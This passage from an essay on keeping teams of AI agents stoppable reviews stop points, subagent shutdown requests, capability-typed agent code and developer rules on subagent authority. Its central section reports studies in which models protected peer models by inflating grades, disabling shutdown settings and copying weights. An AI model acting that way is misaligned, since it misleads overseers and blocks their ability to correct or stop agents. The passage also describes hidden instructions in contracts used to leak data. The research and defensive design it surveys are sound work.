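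Outside enforcement is therefore more dependable than a request, but in a team it has to cover every place where work is happening. *The Law of Stop* (2026) lists at least six points where someone could halt an AI agent, including the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program and the power supply. Halting the model doesn't recall instructions it has already sent, and if one tool is cut off, the agent's program may try another.

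In one current product, a stop order can depend on a subagent's agreement. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature in which one session of the coding agent leads several others. If the user asks the lead to shut down a teammate, the lead sends a request, which the teammate can accept or reject with an explanation. A teammate in the middle of a delicate change might have a good reason to refuse. The user can also select the teammate and press a key to stop it directly. A composable form of corrigibility would need to preserve a path for stop signals. Only the direct route comes close to this, and it requires the user to know which teammate to stop.

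According to the same documentation, a teammate can be required to plan before it acts, but the software approves the plan as soon as it arrives, without the lead reviewing it. The teammate's individual edits and commands still go through permission checks. As in the hospital, a system can have an approval step without anyone judging the whole plan.

### Agents that protect other agents

Overseers also need agents to accept the shutdown of other agents. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, researchers gave eight models jobs that could lead to another model's shutdown, such as grading its work or clearing the server that held its weights. All eight sometimes protected the other model, at rates of up to 99% in some conditions. They inflated its grades, changed a setting to disable the shutdown, or copied its weights to another server. Nobody had asked them to protect other models, and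 they did it more for models that had been cooperative.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs* reports a replication with five of the models. It confirmed that a better past relationship generally led to more protection, but it didn't confirm the size of the effect. The rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original rates by more than 20 percentage points. In the replication, models also protected a human employee from being fired about as much as they protected other AI systems, so the behaviour doesn't seem to be a special loyalty towards AI. It still undermines correction, because a person who relies on one agent's report to decide whether to stop another needs that report to be honest.

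The wording of prompts may affect such results. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind in which models almost never schemed to preserve themselves unless the prompt stressed the importance of their goals. Dawn Song, a researcher on the peer-preservation study, told Fortune that her team's prompts contained no such language. A larger limitation is that the models only read about the other agent and their history with it. The experiments show that a model may resist the shutdown of another agent, but not how often this would happen in a real team.

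The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses recent cases in which large groups of agents misbehaved. It says there is currently no evidence that any agent in one swarm tried to report or stop the misbehavior.

### What developers tell subagents

Developers have written rules about whose instructions an agent should follow. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, an agent's authority depends on its role, not on whether it is a person or an AI. When Claude directs subagents, it has the same role toward them that a user or business customer has toward Claude. Claude should treat what the subagents return as information, not as commands. If an agent relays an approval that it lacks the authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that somebody gave approval. OpenAI's Model Spec similarly gives no authority,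 by default, to instructions that appear in tool outputs.

These rules resemble the condition that answers should inform rather than command. They wouldn't have stopped the hospital's precautions node from recommending a single vote, because its instructions came from a legitimate asker. Anthropic's constitution covers this case with a more general rule, that Claude shouldn't go along with a group of agents drifting towards something its overseers wouldn't want. But a node can follow that rule only if it can see the drift, and the sepsis teams rarely tested the system as a whole.

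### Permissions that a compiler checks

Written rules work only if models follow them. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a system that restricts what an agent's code can do. Agents act by writing programs in a restricted form of the programming language Scala. A program can affect the outside world only through capabilities, which are values that grant access to something, such as a particular file. Each piece of code has a type that lists the capabilities it may use. Before the program runs, the compiler rejects any code that uses a capability not on its list.

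Suppose an agent has to summarise changes in a set of confidential contracts. The contracts arrive in a sealed wrapper, and the agent can process them only with functions that hold no capabilities. Such a function can compare two contracts, but it can't send them over the internet or write them to an unprotected file. Hidden instructions in a contract may trick the agent into writing code to leak its contents, but the compiler will reject that code.

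A capability can also be temporary. The system can give code temporary access to a folder and reject the program if it tries to keep that access afterwards. For one weekend, the hospital's board could lend an agent the power to switch wards to the new system, and the agent's code could not save that power for the next weekend.

These guarantees carry over to larger programs because the compiler checks how the parts fit together. A function's type has to account for the capabilities used by any function it calls, so developers can combine checked parts into a large program and still know what it can access. The guarantee holds for every input and regardless of the model's intent, provided that the compiler, the supporting library and the system that runs the code work correctly. In experiments, agents wrote code in this form with no significant loss in task performance, and the type system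 reliably blocked leaks and malicious side effects.

However, a type records which capabilities a program may use, not whether combining two of them would be harmful, as in Spera's example. A compiler could prevent such harm only if somebody had already identified the dangerous combination and written the types to exclude it. An agent allowed to sign contracts and schedule meetings could still arrange them so that the board can't stop the work in time.
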